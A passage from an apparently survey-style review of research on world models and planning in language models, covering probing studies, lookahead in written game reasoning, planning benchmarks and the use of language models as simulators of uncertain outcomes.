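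The two studies may disagree because their interventions differed in location and method. Steering experiments suggest that most open models of up to 30 billion parameters hold the rhyme at the last word of the first line rather than at the line break. Steering can also add a stronger signal than a model would produce by itself, so a response to steering shows that the model can respond to such a signal, but not that it normally does.

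A planned rhyme is usually only a line away, but Dubois cites 2025 work by Dong and colleagues, who found that activations at the prompt encode general attributes of the whole response. *What's the plan?* also cites experiments in which researchers biased models towards a wrong answer and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it, so the answer must have influenced the reasoning before it appeared in the text. Each of these targets is a single word, an answer or a general attribute, not a series of predicted states. A model that has settled on deleting a folder as its last step may still not represent what the deletion will do.

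### Accurate routes and incoherent maps

A network can also make good predictions with very little information about the state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. When each column has room for 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, using no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

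Vafa and colleagues therefore proposed stricter tests. One of these, the compression test, takes two partial routes that reach the same place and have the same final destination, and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. A score of 1 means it always does. They trained the taxi networks that Beckmann and colleagues later examined, some on shortest routes between two points and others on random walks. They then forced the taxis to take random detours.

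| Training routes | Intersection read correctly by a probe | Compression score | Valid routes with no detours | Detour at 1% of turns | At 10% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The shortest-path network almost always found a valid route, and usually the shortest one, but a few detours were enough to make it fail. Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. Their map contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist, and they concluded that the network had not come close to learning the real map.

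Beckmann and colleagues re-examined the random-walk network and found a much better map in its activations. From these, they could identify 99.6 per cent of intersections at least nine times out of ten. At intersections they had not been fitted on, probes could predict where a legal move would lead in 89 per cent of cases. The researchers also examined 94 pairs of routes that failed the compression test, and in every pair the activations gave the correct shared intersection for both routes.

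The network makes errors mainly when its internal state misrepresents the taxi's position. It represents about 4,500 intersections as directions in a space with far fewer dimensions, so the directions overlap. When a taxi has made many moves and is still far from its destination, which rarely happens in training, the signal for its true position weakens and the signal for another intersection can become stronger. The network then outputs a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the true one. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. The compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, which leaves much of the shortfall unexplained.

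Intersections with the same legal moves, and so the same affordances, tend to be represented by similar directions. Mistaking one for the other often does no immediate harm, because the next turn is legal at both. The network can then correct the mistake using its activations from the last several turns, which still encode where the taxi was.

This defence doesn't apply to the networks trained on shortest paths. By Beckmann and colleagues' standard, only 13 per cent of intersections were identifiable in one of them, and 17 per cent in the other, which was trained on slightly varied shortest paths. The second network was the same size as the random-walk network, so what the training routes covered mattered more than size. Li and colleagues found no similar benefit from adding random moves to their fine-tuning data, but they were adapting an existing model with about 10,000 examples, while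 the random-walk network had learned from 91 million routes.

### Transfer to new questions

If a network's world model is good for only one task, new tasks should expose its gaps. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with an inductive bias probe, which repeatedly fine-tunes a network on small, invented sets of questions whose answers depend only on the true state. A network that builds on the true state should give matching answers for inputs that share a state and usually different answers for inputs that don't.

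They trained a transformer that predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly but did badly on the inductive bias probe. So they fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that described its answers. On five samples of simulated solar systems, they got five different formulas. None was Newton's law, and three left out distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a comparison model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

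With Othello, they fine-tuned a network to output the board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. The network had learned a state abstraction that groups boards by their legal moves, as Li and colleagues had suspected of OthelloGPT. This abstraction is enough to predict legal moves but not to judge which player has more pieces. Across five types of network, those that did better on the inductive bias probe were also better at learning new tasks like judging who has more pieces.

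The failure on orbits depends partly on the network's design. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) repeated a simplified version of the experiment and varied how many past positions the network received. Given a long history, the network fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, but given only two positions, it computed gravitational forces internally. Two positions are enough to work out a planet's velocity but too few to fit an ellipse, so restricting the input led the network to learn the more general model, based on forces.

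### From small transformers to agents

Most of these networks learned a single small world from scratch. Training on prediction can produce a faithful map, an accurate belief state or a crude grouping by legal moves, but we can't tell from these networks which of the three a large language model has for a given website or program. In the taxi networks, what the network learned depended on whether the training routes strayed from the best path. An agent trained mainly on successful demonstrations might similarly have a poor model of what follows a mistake, though nobody has shown this by probing one.

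Evidence from larger models is mixed. Vafa and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, which is now several generations old, on puzzles about seating three people. It solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the arrangement, but scored only 0.21 on compression because it often accepted different further clues after two equivalent sets of clues. Dubois notes that Llama 2 encodes places and dates linearly, but these are fixed facts, not the effects of actions.

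An agent on an unfamiliar website also has to build part of its world model from the context. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that a language model's activations can reorganize to reflect a structure described in a long context. It also cites Lepori and colleagues (2026), who argue that the language model may be unable to use this structure in its later predictions. An agent could therefore represent the site accurately in its activations and still fail to use that representation when it acts.

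None of these experiments tests whether a model drops unlikely outcomes of its own actions. Each move in the taxi and container tasks has only one possible result, and Shai and colleagues' networks observe a random process without acting on it.

Few researchers appear to have probed agents during interactive work such as browsing or programming. Fitting a probe requires knowing the true state at every step, and Li and colleagues point out that realistic text datasets rarely come with a simulator that tracks it. The state an agent writes into its context is easier to test, because researchers can hide part of it, as in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026), and see whether the agent succeeds less often.

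## How far ahead language models look, and whether they act on it

Before a language model makes a move in a game, it often writes out possible moves, the opponent's replies and its own answers to them. Researchers can therefore measure how far ahead it looks by reading the text, which they can't do with a person thinking silently. They can also delete part of the text and see whether the model still makes the same move.

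### Search trees in written reasoning

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, did both with four-in-a-row, the game used earlier to measure planning depth in people. (They are not the Chen and colleagues who proposed just-in-time construal.) Two players take turns putting a piece on any empty square of a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The 27 entrants included a few models entered twice, at different levels of reasoning effort. Every pair played four games, for a total of 1,404. The analysis covers only the 14 entrants whose full reasoning was available, which produced 9,696 reasoning texts, because developers release only summaries for the other 13, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

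GPT-5 converted each text into a search tree. The moves that the player considered making form the first level, the replies it expected form the second, and so on. The tree includes only moves named in the text. A person also converted 140 of the texts. GPT-5's tree had the same maximum depth as the person's in 98.6 per cent of these and was identical in 75 per cent. Most of the mismatches were small.

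The average maximum depth was 1.78 moves, counting each player's moves separately, and ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 across the 14 models. So a typical model wrote down its own move and often one reply.

Models with larger search trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, also won more games at high reasoning effort than at medium effort. Its weights were the same, so the extra reasoning must have helped. Breadth, the number of first moves a model considered, predicted its win rate (*p* = 0.0025), but depth made no significant difference once breadth was taken into account (*p* = 0.82). The analysis could have missed a modest benefit from depth, because it covered only 14 models and those that searched more broadly also tended to search deeper.

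### Which parts of the tree affect the move

A model may write out a long line of play and then choose its move without using it. To test for this, Chen and colleagues compared four rules for choosing a move. All four score a board with the same type of formula, based on how central each side's pieces are and how many unblocked twos, threes and fours that side has.

- The full-tree rule scores the boards at the ends of the branches and works backwards, assuming that each player picks the best move available.
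- The myopic rule scores the board immediately after each first move and ignores everything deeper.
- The discount rule mixes the two, with a weight between 0 and 1 for the deeper boards.
- The no-tree rule ignores the text and scores every legal move.

Suppose move A leads to a board worth 5, but the text includes a reply that reduces this to 1. Move B leads to a board worth 3, and a reply to it reduces this to 2. Move B is better under the full-tree rule, and move A is better under the myopic rule.

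The myopic rule predicted the moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough data. When the two rules disagreed, the myopic rule alone was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule alone 512 times. In the discount rule, the best weight for the deeper boards was close to zero for every model. With a more general scoring formula, the best weight was zero for ten models and between 0.21 and 0.44 for the other three.

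The full-tree rule may do badly partly because the trees include few replies. Those made by hand contain about 5.7 first moves per text but only 1.3 replies, so most first moves have no reply. The rule therefore compares some boards after the opponent's reply with others before it. An extra opposing piece tends to make a board look worse, so the rule may underrate the moves that the model examined most closely, including the one it chose.

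The name "myopic" is also slightly misleading. An opponent with an unblocked three can win next turn, so a formula that counts threes already includes a prediction. Models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more games.

Deleting text avoids the problem of incomplete trees. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph of three models' reasoning with the first move discussed and the depth of lookahead. Chen and colleagues then deleted some paragraphs and made the model choose again without further reasoning.

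| Text deleted | How often the move changed |
|---|---|
| The final decision | 0–2.1% |
| The final decision and the longest discussion of a rejected move | 0–1.2% |
| The final decision and all discussion of the chosen move | 32%, 39% and 60% |
| The same, but keeping paragraphs that mention only first moves | 2.5–4.5% |
| The same, but also keeping paragraphs that mention only replies | 2.1–3.7% |

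The written reasoning clearly affects the move, and most of the effect remains without the deeper analysis. However, a paragraph that mentions only a first move may contain a verdict, such as "this is my strongest option", that the model reached by looking further ahead, in which case keeping the paragraph also keeps the result of the deeper analysis. A stricter test would rewrite a deep line of play so that the chosen move loses, then check whether the model chooses a different move.

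In 40 to 68 per cent of cases, the models made the same move even with all discussion of that move deleted from their reasoning. They may have relied on their opening description of the board, or the network may have found the move without using the written reasoning. Someone monitoring an agent by reading its reasoning could therefore credit it with foresight that it didn't use.

### Why the comparison with people is difficult

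Bas van Opheusden and colleagues estimated that human players look four to six moves ahead in this game, and found that a tree-search rule predicted their choices better than a myopic one. Chen and colleagues conclude that human expertise depends on deep search, while language models write out deep lines of play but fail to act on them. They also warn that the depth figures for humans and models come from different procedures.

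The human figure comes from fitting a search program to people's moves, and the program's tree includes replies that a person might never mention. The figure for language models counts only what they wrote. A network can compute something without writing it down, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it represented a rhyme before starting the line, so 1.78 is closer to a minimum than an estimate of the true depth. Fitting the human search program to the language models' moves would be a fairer comparison, as would extracting trees from people who think aloud.

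The result also comes from one game and from models, mostly from 2025, whose developers release their full reasoning. The strongest models may plan differently.

Ignoring moves imagined far ahead could be sensible. A language model that often loses track of the board after three moves would do better to disregard what it imagines at the fourth, just as planners with poor world models do better with shorter horizons. Chen and colleagues suggest this explanation and another based on effort. A person has a reason to stop thinking when it no longer affects the decision, whereas a language model may have had little pressure in training to cut analysis it doesn't use.

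### False first steps

A model's plans may also be worse at the start of an answer than later. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026) argues that this happens because people's prompts differ subtly from text the model writes itself. When the kind of prompt is unfamiliar, many continuations are plausible, and the model defaults to what is usual for that kind of task. As the model's own text fills the context, fewer continuations remain plausible, and its plan shifts and then settles.

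Researchers had two small models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, write 69 lists of 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults, then used the activations at each point to predict later numbers in the list. The predictions were much worse for numbers further ahead. But at a fixed distance of eight tokens, or about three numbers, they improved as the list went on, until they explained nearly 80 per cent of the variance for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen.

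This fits the theory, but repetition could produce the same pattern. The models always output the most probable next token, which often makes a language model repeat itself. A repeating list is easy to predict whether or not the model has a plan. Each regression also had only 69 examples for more than 3,500 possible inputs, so a close fit needs to be checked on new lists.

In another experiment, the models saw 64 random numbers from a bell curve and had to continue the series. Llama's first number averaged −1.9 when the true mean was 10, and 43.7 when it was 50. Yan and colleagues then replaced the examples with 64 numbers that the model had written itself. The averages became 9.4 and 49.2, as the theory predicts. However, Llama's first number moved further from the true mean when that mean was 30 or −30, and Qwen's didn't change significantly for any of the seven means.

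The evidence for false first steps is therefore mixed, and it comes from lists of numbers, where the model's output has no consequences. If agents do plan worst at the start, an irreversible first action would be the greatest danger.

### Committing to a plan before seeing everything

An agent that can't see the whole state can plan all the way to its goal by guessing what it doesn't know, or plan only as far as it can see. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) call the first strategy aggressive and the second conservative in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*.

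In one game, the agent knows which of nine rooms contains a coin but not how the rooms connect. An aggressive agent assumes a layout, writes out the whole route and replans when a move fails. A conservative agent uses only the connections it has seen, so it walks into an unexplored room, looks around and plans again. Some aggressive agents also received statistics about the layouts, for instance that room 2 is directly east of room 1 in 86 per cent of them.

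The table shows the ranges for three models, DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, over 100 problems. Every agent in the table found the coin at least 99 per cent of the time.

| Strategy | Failed attempts per problem | Calls to the model per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0–0.1 | 4.2–4.5 |
| Aggressive without statistics | 2.6–3.1 | 3.6–4.1 |
| Aggressive with statistics | 1.5–1.6 | 2.5–2.6 |
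| Aggressive with statistics, then conservative after some failures | 1.0–1.1 | 2.7–3.0 |

Blind guessing saves less than one call per problem and adds about three failed attempts. With accurate statistics, guessing saves nearly two calls and adds about one and a half failures. But the conservative agents never received the statistics, so part of the saving may come from better information. An agent could use the same statistics to decide which door to try first without assuming that any connection exists. Huang and colleagues leave this intermediate strategy to future work.

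The models also wrote a formal description of the rooms, from which a classical planner worked out the route. The aggressive version of this method records guesses as facts, so a connection with an 86 per cent chance of existing is treated as certain. This is determinization applied to a belief state. It normally relies on replanning to correct wrong guesses, which can't work if the agent trusts its expectations over its observations. Gemini sometimes put a likely connection back into its description after observing that it didn't exist. When it had the statistics, its failures from contradicting known facts rose from 0.47 to 0.79 per problem.

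When an attempt fails in this game, the move is rejected and the agent tries again. Huang and colleagues sensibly recommend conservative planning where failures are costly or irreversible, such as in an automated laboratory, but their experiments include no such failures.

### Learning when to plan

How often an agent should plan is a separate question from how far ahead it should look. ReAct, a widely used agent design, has the model reason before every action. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał et al., 2025) compares this with never planning and with planning at fixed intervals. The tests used Llama-3.3-70B in Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft, and in a maze-like network with hidden connections.

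In both environments, agents that planned at intermediate intervals did best. In the hidden network, those that planned before every action also retraced their steps the most. Paglieri and colleagues think that frequent planning makes behaviour unstable, because each new plan can pull the agent away from one it hasn't finished. On their account, an agent should make a new plan only if

expected value with the new plan − expected value with the old plan > cost of tokens + cost of delay + cost of instability.

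FF-Replan makes a new plan only when the world departs from what the old plan predicted. Language models prompted to plan only when necessary tended to plan at every step or not at all.

Paglieri and colleagues trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to decide for itself when to plan. They first trained it to imitate 1,024 Crafter games in which a larger model had planned at varying intervals. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, with a penalty for every token of a plan. It did better than an agent trained the same way on examples with the plans removed. Without the examples, reinforcement learning produced an agent that did worse when it was allowed to plan than when it wasn't.

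The trained agent, a smaller model, slightly outscored the untrained 70B model (0.387 to 0.379) with 85 per cent fewer tokens. This comparison overstates the benefit of choosing when to plan, since the trained agent had also practised the game. With a higher penalty, the agent wrote fewer plans without scoring much lower, perhaps because it had learned to do some of the planning in its weights. If so, search trees extracted from its text would miss that part of its planning.

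### Learning how long to think

Another approach trains a model to reason for only as long as it helps. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, adapted Russell and Wefald's value of computation into a score for a piece of written reasoning:

log *P*(correct answer | question, reasoning) − log *P*(correct answer | question) − cost per token × number of tokens.

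Suppose a short piece of reasoning raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8. The gain is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. A longer piece that raises it to 0.9 gains 1.50, so the longer piece is better only if the penalty for its extra tokens is less than 0.12.

Russell and Wefald's agent has to estimate the value of a computation before doing it. De Sabbata and colleagues score a piece of reasoning after the model has generated it, using the correct answer, which a model in use doesn't have. Their method generates four pieces of reasoning for each question, fine-tunes the model on those that score above average, and repeats. The model learns to think longer about some questions than others, without calculating whether each thought is worthwhile.

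On questions about science, common sense, mathematics and logic, Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.5 per cent with an average of 146 tokens of reasoning. A training method that rewarded only correct answers gave 61.9 per cent with 215 tokens, and prompting with worked examples gave 56.4 per cent with 254. None of these tasks involves acting in an environment. An agent's reasoning is harder to score this way because a bad plan may not cause problems until many steps later.

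### Planning benchmarks

In 2023, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues reported that language models did badly on simple planning problems. In 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models can't produce correct plans by themselves because they lack a world model. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) still found that none of nine models planned robustly across five kinds of problem.

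Newer models have overturned the general claim. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on 360 new problems of eight kinds. These were much harder than the problems in PlanBench, the usual test for language models. The new block-stacking problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench. Each model received the rules in a formal language and had to write a plan without using tools, and a program checked whether the plan worked. In a second version of the problems, random strings replaced all the meaningful names.

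| Program | Problems solved, out of 360 | With names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Corrêa and colleagues attribute much of the improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 to training for reasoning, although the two models differ in other ways. More reasoning doesn't always make up for a harder problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote many more reasoning tokens when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536, and still solved 14 fewer problems. The classical planners often need only seconds on one processor core, while the language models need clusters of specialized chips.

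Some models now score close to the maximum on PlanBench. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents (2025)* reports an average of about 97 per cent for Gemini-3-Flash on four of its datasets. GPT-5-mini averaged 77 per cent by itself and 92 per cent in a system that writes a formal description of the problem.

The models in the four-in-a-row study wrote down fewer than two moves on average, yet language models now produce correct plans with hundreds of steps. One reason is that many long plans need little search. In block-stacking problems, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required towers from the bottom up. This takes more moves than necessary, but it always works and doesn't require the model to compare the long-term results of different moves. Corrêa and colleagues found that language models did particularly well where the same sequence of actions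 repeats. In Sokoban, a puzzle where a box pushed into a corner is stuck there, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of 45 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, examined whether Gemini 3 Pro's plans were also as short as possible. The task was to dig labelled blocks out of towers and stack them. With one labelled block per tower, the shortest plan has

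2 × (number of blocks to clear away) + 2 × (number of labelled blocks − 1)

actions, and the model can find it by clearing each labelled block and stacking it in turn. Gemini found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 labelled blocks, while the classical planners struggled beyond about 25.

When each tower contained two labelled blocks, this procedure no longer gave the shortest plan. Gemini still solved about 58 per cent of the problems, but the share with a shortest plan fell from 21 to 10 per cent, and its valid plans were typically 25 to 35 per cent too long. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that it had learned a good procedure for the simpler task and fell back on a worse one here. (The figure of 21 per cent is hard to reconcile with their claim that Gemini's successful plans for the simpler task were almost always optimal.)

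In these benchmarks, the prompt contains the complete rules, and every action has one certain result. A high score therefore shows that a language model can make a long plan when given a full model of a small world, but not which outcomes the language model would leave out if it had to supply the rules itself.

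## Language models as simulators of uncertain outcomes

Planning benchmarks come with complete rules, but nobody can write these down for an unfamiliar website or a negotiation, so a planner may instead use a language model to predict what each action will do. The model can predict the most likely next state correctly but assign the wrong probabilities to the other states. Even if it predicts most single steps correctly, plans that succeed in simulation can fail in the real environment. Researchers have tested these two problems separately.

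### Searching over predicted states

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023) describes Reasoning via Planning (RAP), the method mentioned earlier for stacking blocks. One language model both proposes the actions and, with a different prompt, predicts the states that would follow. The states need not be physical. In a maths problem, as Hu and Shu explain, an action is a step in the derivation and the next state includes the new conclusion.

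RAP searches over these predictions with Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that many game-playing programs use. It repeats four steps:

1. Follow the existing tree from the current state to its edge, preferring branches that have done well or that it has rarely tried.
2. Use the language model to propose actions at that point and to predict the state after each one.
3. Continue with more proposed actions and predicted states until the problem ends or the rollout reaches a depth limit.
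4. Use the rewards from the rollout to update the estimated value of every action along the path.

The whole search takes place inside the language model's predictions, with no contact with the real environment. The reward for each step is

*r* = *r*₁^*α* × *r*₂^(1−*α*).

Here *r*₁ is the probability that the language model gives to the action. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that *r*₂ measures how well the predicted state fits the goal. The value of *α* sets the balance between the two. Suppose *α* is 0.5. Moving the red block has a probability of 0.8, but the state it leads to scores only 0.2, so the reward is √0.16 = 0.4. Moving the blue block has a probability of 0.4 and leads to a state that scores 0.9, so the reward is √0.36 = 0.6. The search favours moving the blue block, although the model gives the red move a higher probability.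 However, the same network produces the action, the predicted state and the score, so an impossible state can earn a high reward.

A language model may give different answers to the same prompt. *PlanU* (Deng, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that RAP therefore asks for the next state several times and keeps the most frequent answer. This voting removes occasional errors when an action has one certain result, but it amounts to determinization when the result is uncertain. Suppose the traveller's train has a 10 per cent chance of being cancelled, and a simulator correctly predicts a cancellation in 10 per cent of samples. A majority of five samples will predict a cancellation less than one time in a hundred, and taking more samples makes that even less likely.

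Newer methods may also evaluate an action using one predicted future. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), for example, trains an agent by predicting a single next observation for each candidate action and estimating the value of the resulting state.

### Is the likeliest next state right?

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested predictions in five text environments. ALFWorld consists of household chores, SciWorld of simple science experiments and TextWorld of text adventures. WebShop imitates an online shop, and StableToolBench imitates the responses of software tools. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the environment's response exactly.

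| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 65% | 77% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld | 57% | 73% | 99% |
| TextWorld | 18% | 49% | 71% |
| WebShop | 59% | 57% | 79% |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 0% | 49% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did at least as well as the other six prompted models in every test except WebShop with examples, where Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 66 per cent. The much smaller Qwen model beat them all after fine-tuning on recorded interactions. It needed about 20,000 episodes to approach its best accuracy in the first three environments and about 70,000 in WebShop. In StableToolBench, it was still improving at 160,000 examples.

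Exact matching probably understates how well the prompted models predict outcomes. GPT-5 scored 13 per cent on SciWorld with no examples, far below the 41 per cent of the weaker GPT-4o-mini, but 49 per cent with three examples. It can't have learned much about how SciWorld works from three examples, so it probably learned mainly how to word its answers.

The near-perfect scores also may not carry over to realistic settings. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, Li and colleagues gave the simulator a full description of the starting state, which can include the contents of closed drawers that the agent hasn't opened. These environments also follow fixed rules, so the simulator rarely has to choose between possible results. A realistic state may be too large for one prompt, as *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out, and a fixed prompt can then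 leave out the evidence that determines the next observation.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* simulates settings closer to those in which agents work. Its developers trained two simulators on more than 10 million recorded interactions in seven settings, including terminals, software projects, web browsers and Android phones. Their benchmark compares each prediction with the one observation that occurred when another model, such as Claude Opus 4.6, attempted an established agent task. It grades predictions on five dimensions instead of requiring an exact match. The developers report that their simulators beat existing frontier models. But they created the benchmark themselves, and a simulator could do well on it without assigning the right probabilities to other observations that might have occurred.

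### Are the probabilities right?

Deng and colleagues use an example of two stocks to show why the probabilities matter. The first stock always earns a profit of 0.9. The second earns 1 with a probability of 60 per cent and otherwise nothing, so its average profit is 0.6. A planner that keeps only the most likely outcome predicts a profit of 1 from the second stock and buys it. They also made 20 per cent of actions fail in a block-stacking task, and several planners based on language models did much worse than when every action worked.

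Their planner, PlanU, lets one action lead to several states in the search tree. For each action, it stores a set of quantiles that describe the distribution of the total reward, and it adjusts them after each trial. With ten quantiles, the second stock would have roughly four at 0 and six at 1. By default, PlanU ranks actions by the average of their quantiles plus a bonus for unfamiliar states. This ranking ignores differences in risk between actions with the same average, but the designer can choose another rule.

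PlanU takes its next states and rewards from the environment, so it learns the probabilities of outcomes by trying actions repeatedly. The language model supplies only a starting estimate for each action. This works in a game that the agent can restart, but not for actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a customer's file. PlanU's results are therefore evidence that planners should represent several outcomes, but they don't show whether a language model can predict the probabilities of those outcomes.

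A planner cannot easily read the probability of a state directly from a language model, because the model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) describes this mismatch. For example, "The train is cancelled" and "the service will not run" are different sequences that describe the same state, so the planner has to add the probabilities of all such wordings.

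A planner could instead sample many predictions and count how often each outcome occurs. This works only if the model can sample outcomes in the right proportions. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) tested this with distributions stated in the prompt. In one test, three Gemini models played a security agent that had to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. Over 1,024 separate calls, each model had a server that it inspected only 0.1 to 3.4 per cent of the time. An attacker who had watched the agent could therefore succeed in at least 96.6 per cent of attempts, compared with 75 per cent against an agent that followed its instructions.

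The models failed even though they had been told the odds and often described the distribution correctly in their written reasoning. Changing the sampling settings didn't fix the problem. Post-training may make it worse. When asked for a random digit, Qwen3-8B gave one digit a probability of 66 per cent and another 31 per cent, while its base version gave each digit a probability between 5 and 14 per cent.

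Gu and colleagues also found that strong models can convert a random number in the prompt into a sample from a simple distribution. A planner can therefore leave the randomness to an ordinary program and use the language model only to estimate the odds. The language model can also write the simulator as code that draws its own random numbers, though with either approach the estimated odds may be wrong. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) takes the second approach and uses data to correct the model's proposals. Its planner still scored lower in grid puzzles with random events than in the deterministic versions.

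### Do simulators leave out rare outcomes?

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether language models under-represent rare outcomes when they simulate next states, so the evidence is indirect. Such a test would be simple. Researchers could take an environment with known odds, such as a robot arm that drops one block in a hundred, have a model predict the next state thousands of times from the same situation, and count the drops.

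Some simulators would omit rare outcomes even if the underlying model gave every outcome the right probability. Many always output the most probable token, so a 10 per cent outcome never appears if it depends on a single token. Random sampling often has a similar effect. The recommended settings for Qwen3 include a temperature of 0.6, which means raising each token's probability to the power 1/0.6 and rescaling. If "running" has a 90 per cent chance and "cancelled" has 10 per cent, this changes them to 97.5 and 2.5 per cent. Another setting then keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up 95 per cent, which removes "cancelled" because "running" already exceeds that total. With these settings applied in the usual order, a choice between two tokens loses any outcome below about 15 per cent.

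A model can also consider several outcomes in its reasoning and then output only one. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a trained model predicts a customer's reply to a service agent. The model writes about several plausible replies, then outputs one of them as the next state. A planner that reads only the final output has no access to the others.

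*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu et al., 2026) provides the closest measurement of predicted odds. It tested models on the probability that a price on Polymarket, a market for bets on future events, would stay the same over five minutes, an hour or a day. GPT-6-Luna and GPT-6-Sol overestimated this probability, and by more over longer periods. A small Qwen model fine-tuned on past trades matched the true frequency over all three. In a separate test over 24 hours, GPT-6-Luna predicted no change in 34 per cent of cases when it saw only one trader's orders, but the price stayed the same in only 3.6 per cent. These errors suggest a bias towards predicting that the world will stay as it is, rather than a general neglect of rare outcomes, because no change was itself the rare outcome in this test. Such a bias could lead an agent to underestimate disruptions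 even when they are common.

A language model can describe rare failures when asked, but someone has to think of the failure first. For example, *Qwen-AgentWorld* includes an instruction to simulate a computer with 2 GB of free disk space, on which an installation downloads normally and then fails while unpacking. The paper uses such instructions to train agents on events that seldom occur in real environments. *WorldLLM* (2025) offers a way to find what a simulator omits without listing it in advance. It trains an agent to seek out transitions to which the current simulator assigns a low probability, then uses them to revise a set of written hypotheses about the world. This is practical only where the agent can explore safely.

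### Do plans work outside the simulator?

Ni and colleagues tested this with Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and all the orders take effect at the same time. The agent succeeded if, after ten phases, it held at least as many supply centres as it started with. A fixed program controlled the agent and its six opponents from 500 starting positions, both in the real game engine and inside each simulator. Ni and colleagues then replayed the agent's simulated orders in the engine, where the opponents responded to the real board. When the agent played directly in the engine, it succeeded 65 per cent of the time.

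| Simulator | Orders given to the simulator | Success inside it | Success when replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | All players' | 56% | 51% |
| GPT-6-Sol | All players' | 41% | 41% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | Only the agent's | 83% | 41% |
| GPT-6-Sol | Only the agent's | 84% | 40% |

Given only the agent's orders, as in a real game, both simulators predicted success about twice as often as it occurred on replay. Part of this gap arose because the replayed orders were fixed in advance, so the agent couldn't replan when the real board differed from the simulated one. A fairer measure of the overestimate is the gap between the success rates of 83 per cent in the simulator and 65 per cent in the engine, because the agent could respond to the current board in both.

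The optimism disappeared when the simulators received every player's orders, so the main difficulty was predicting the opponents. In the phases where players move and fight, no simulator predicted the next board better than a rule that carried out the agent's orders and left everyone else in place. Larger models and longer histories helped little. Ni and colleagues recommend planning against a distribution of the opponents' possible orders instead of one prediction.

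Simulators did not generally overstate agents' success in the environments that Li and colleagues studied, where the agent is the only one acting. Averaged over seven agents, success in ALFWorld was 58 per cent inside the fine-tuned Qwen simulator, 59 per cent when plans were replayed and 62 per cent in the real environment. In WebShop the figures were 22, 20 and 30 per cent. If each WebShop prediction independently had a 79 per cent chance of being right, five in a row would all be right only 31 per cent of the time. Yet replayed plans succeeded about two-thirds as often as agents in the real environment, so many of the errors probably didn't affect whether the plan succeeded.

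Li and colleagues trained the simulator on records from GPT-4o, and it was less reliable for agents that behaved differently. GPT-4o-mini always succeeded at TextWorld inside the simulator but only 69 per cent of the time on replay. The simulation lemma predicts this problem for a policy that departs from the data. In another experiment, on SciWorld, training on records from four agents instead of one raised GPT-4o-mini's replayed success from 49 to 81 per cent of its real success, although none of the records were its own.

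### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

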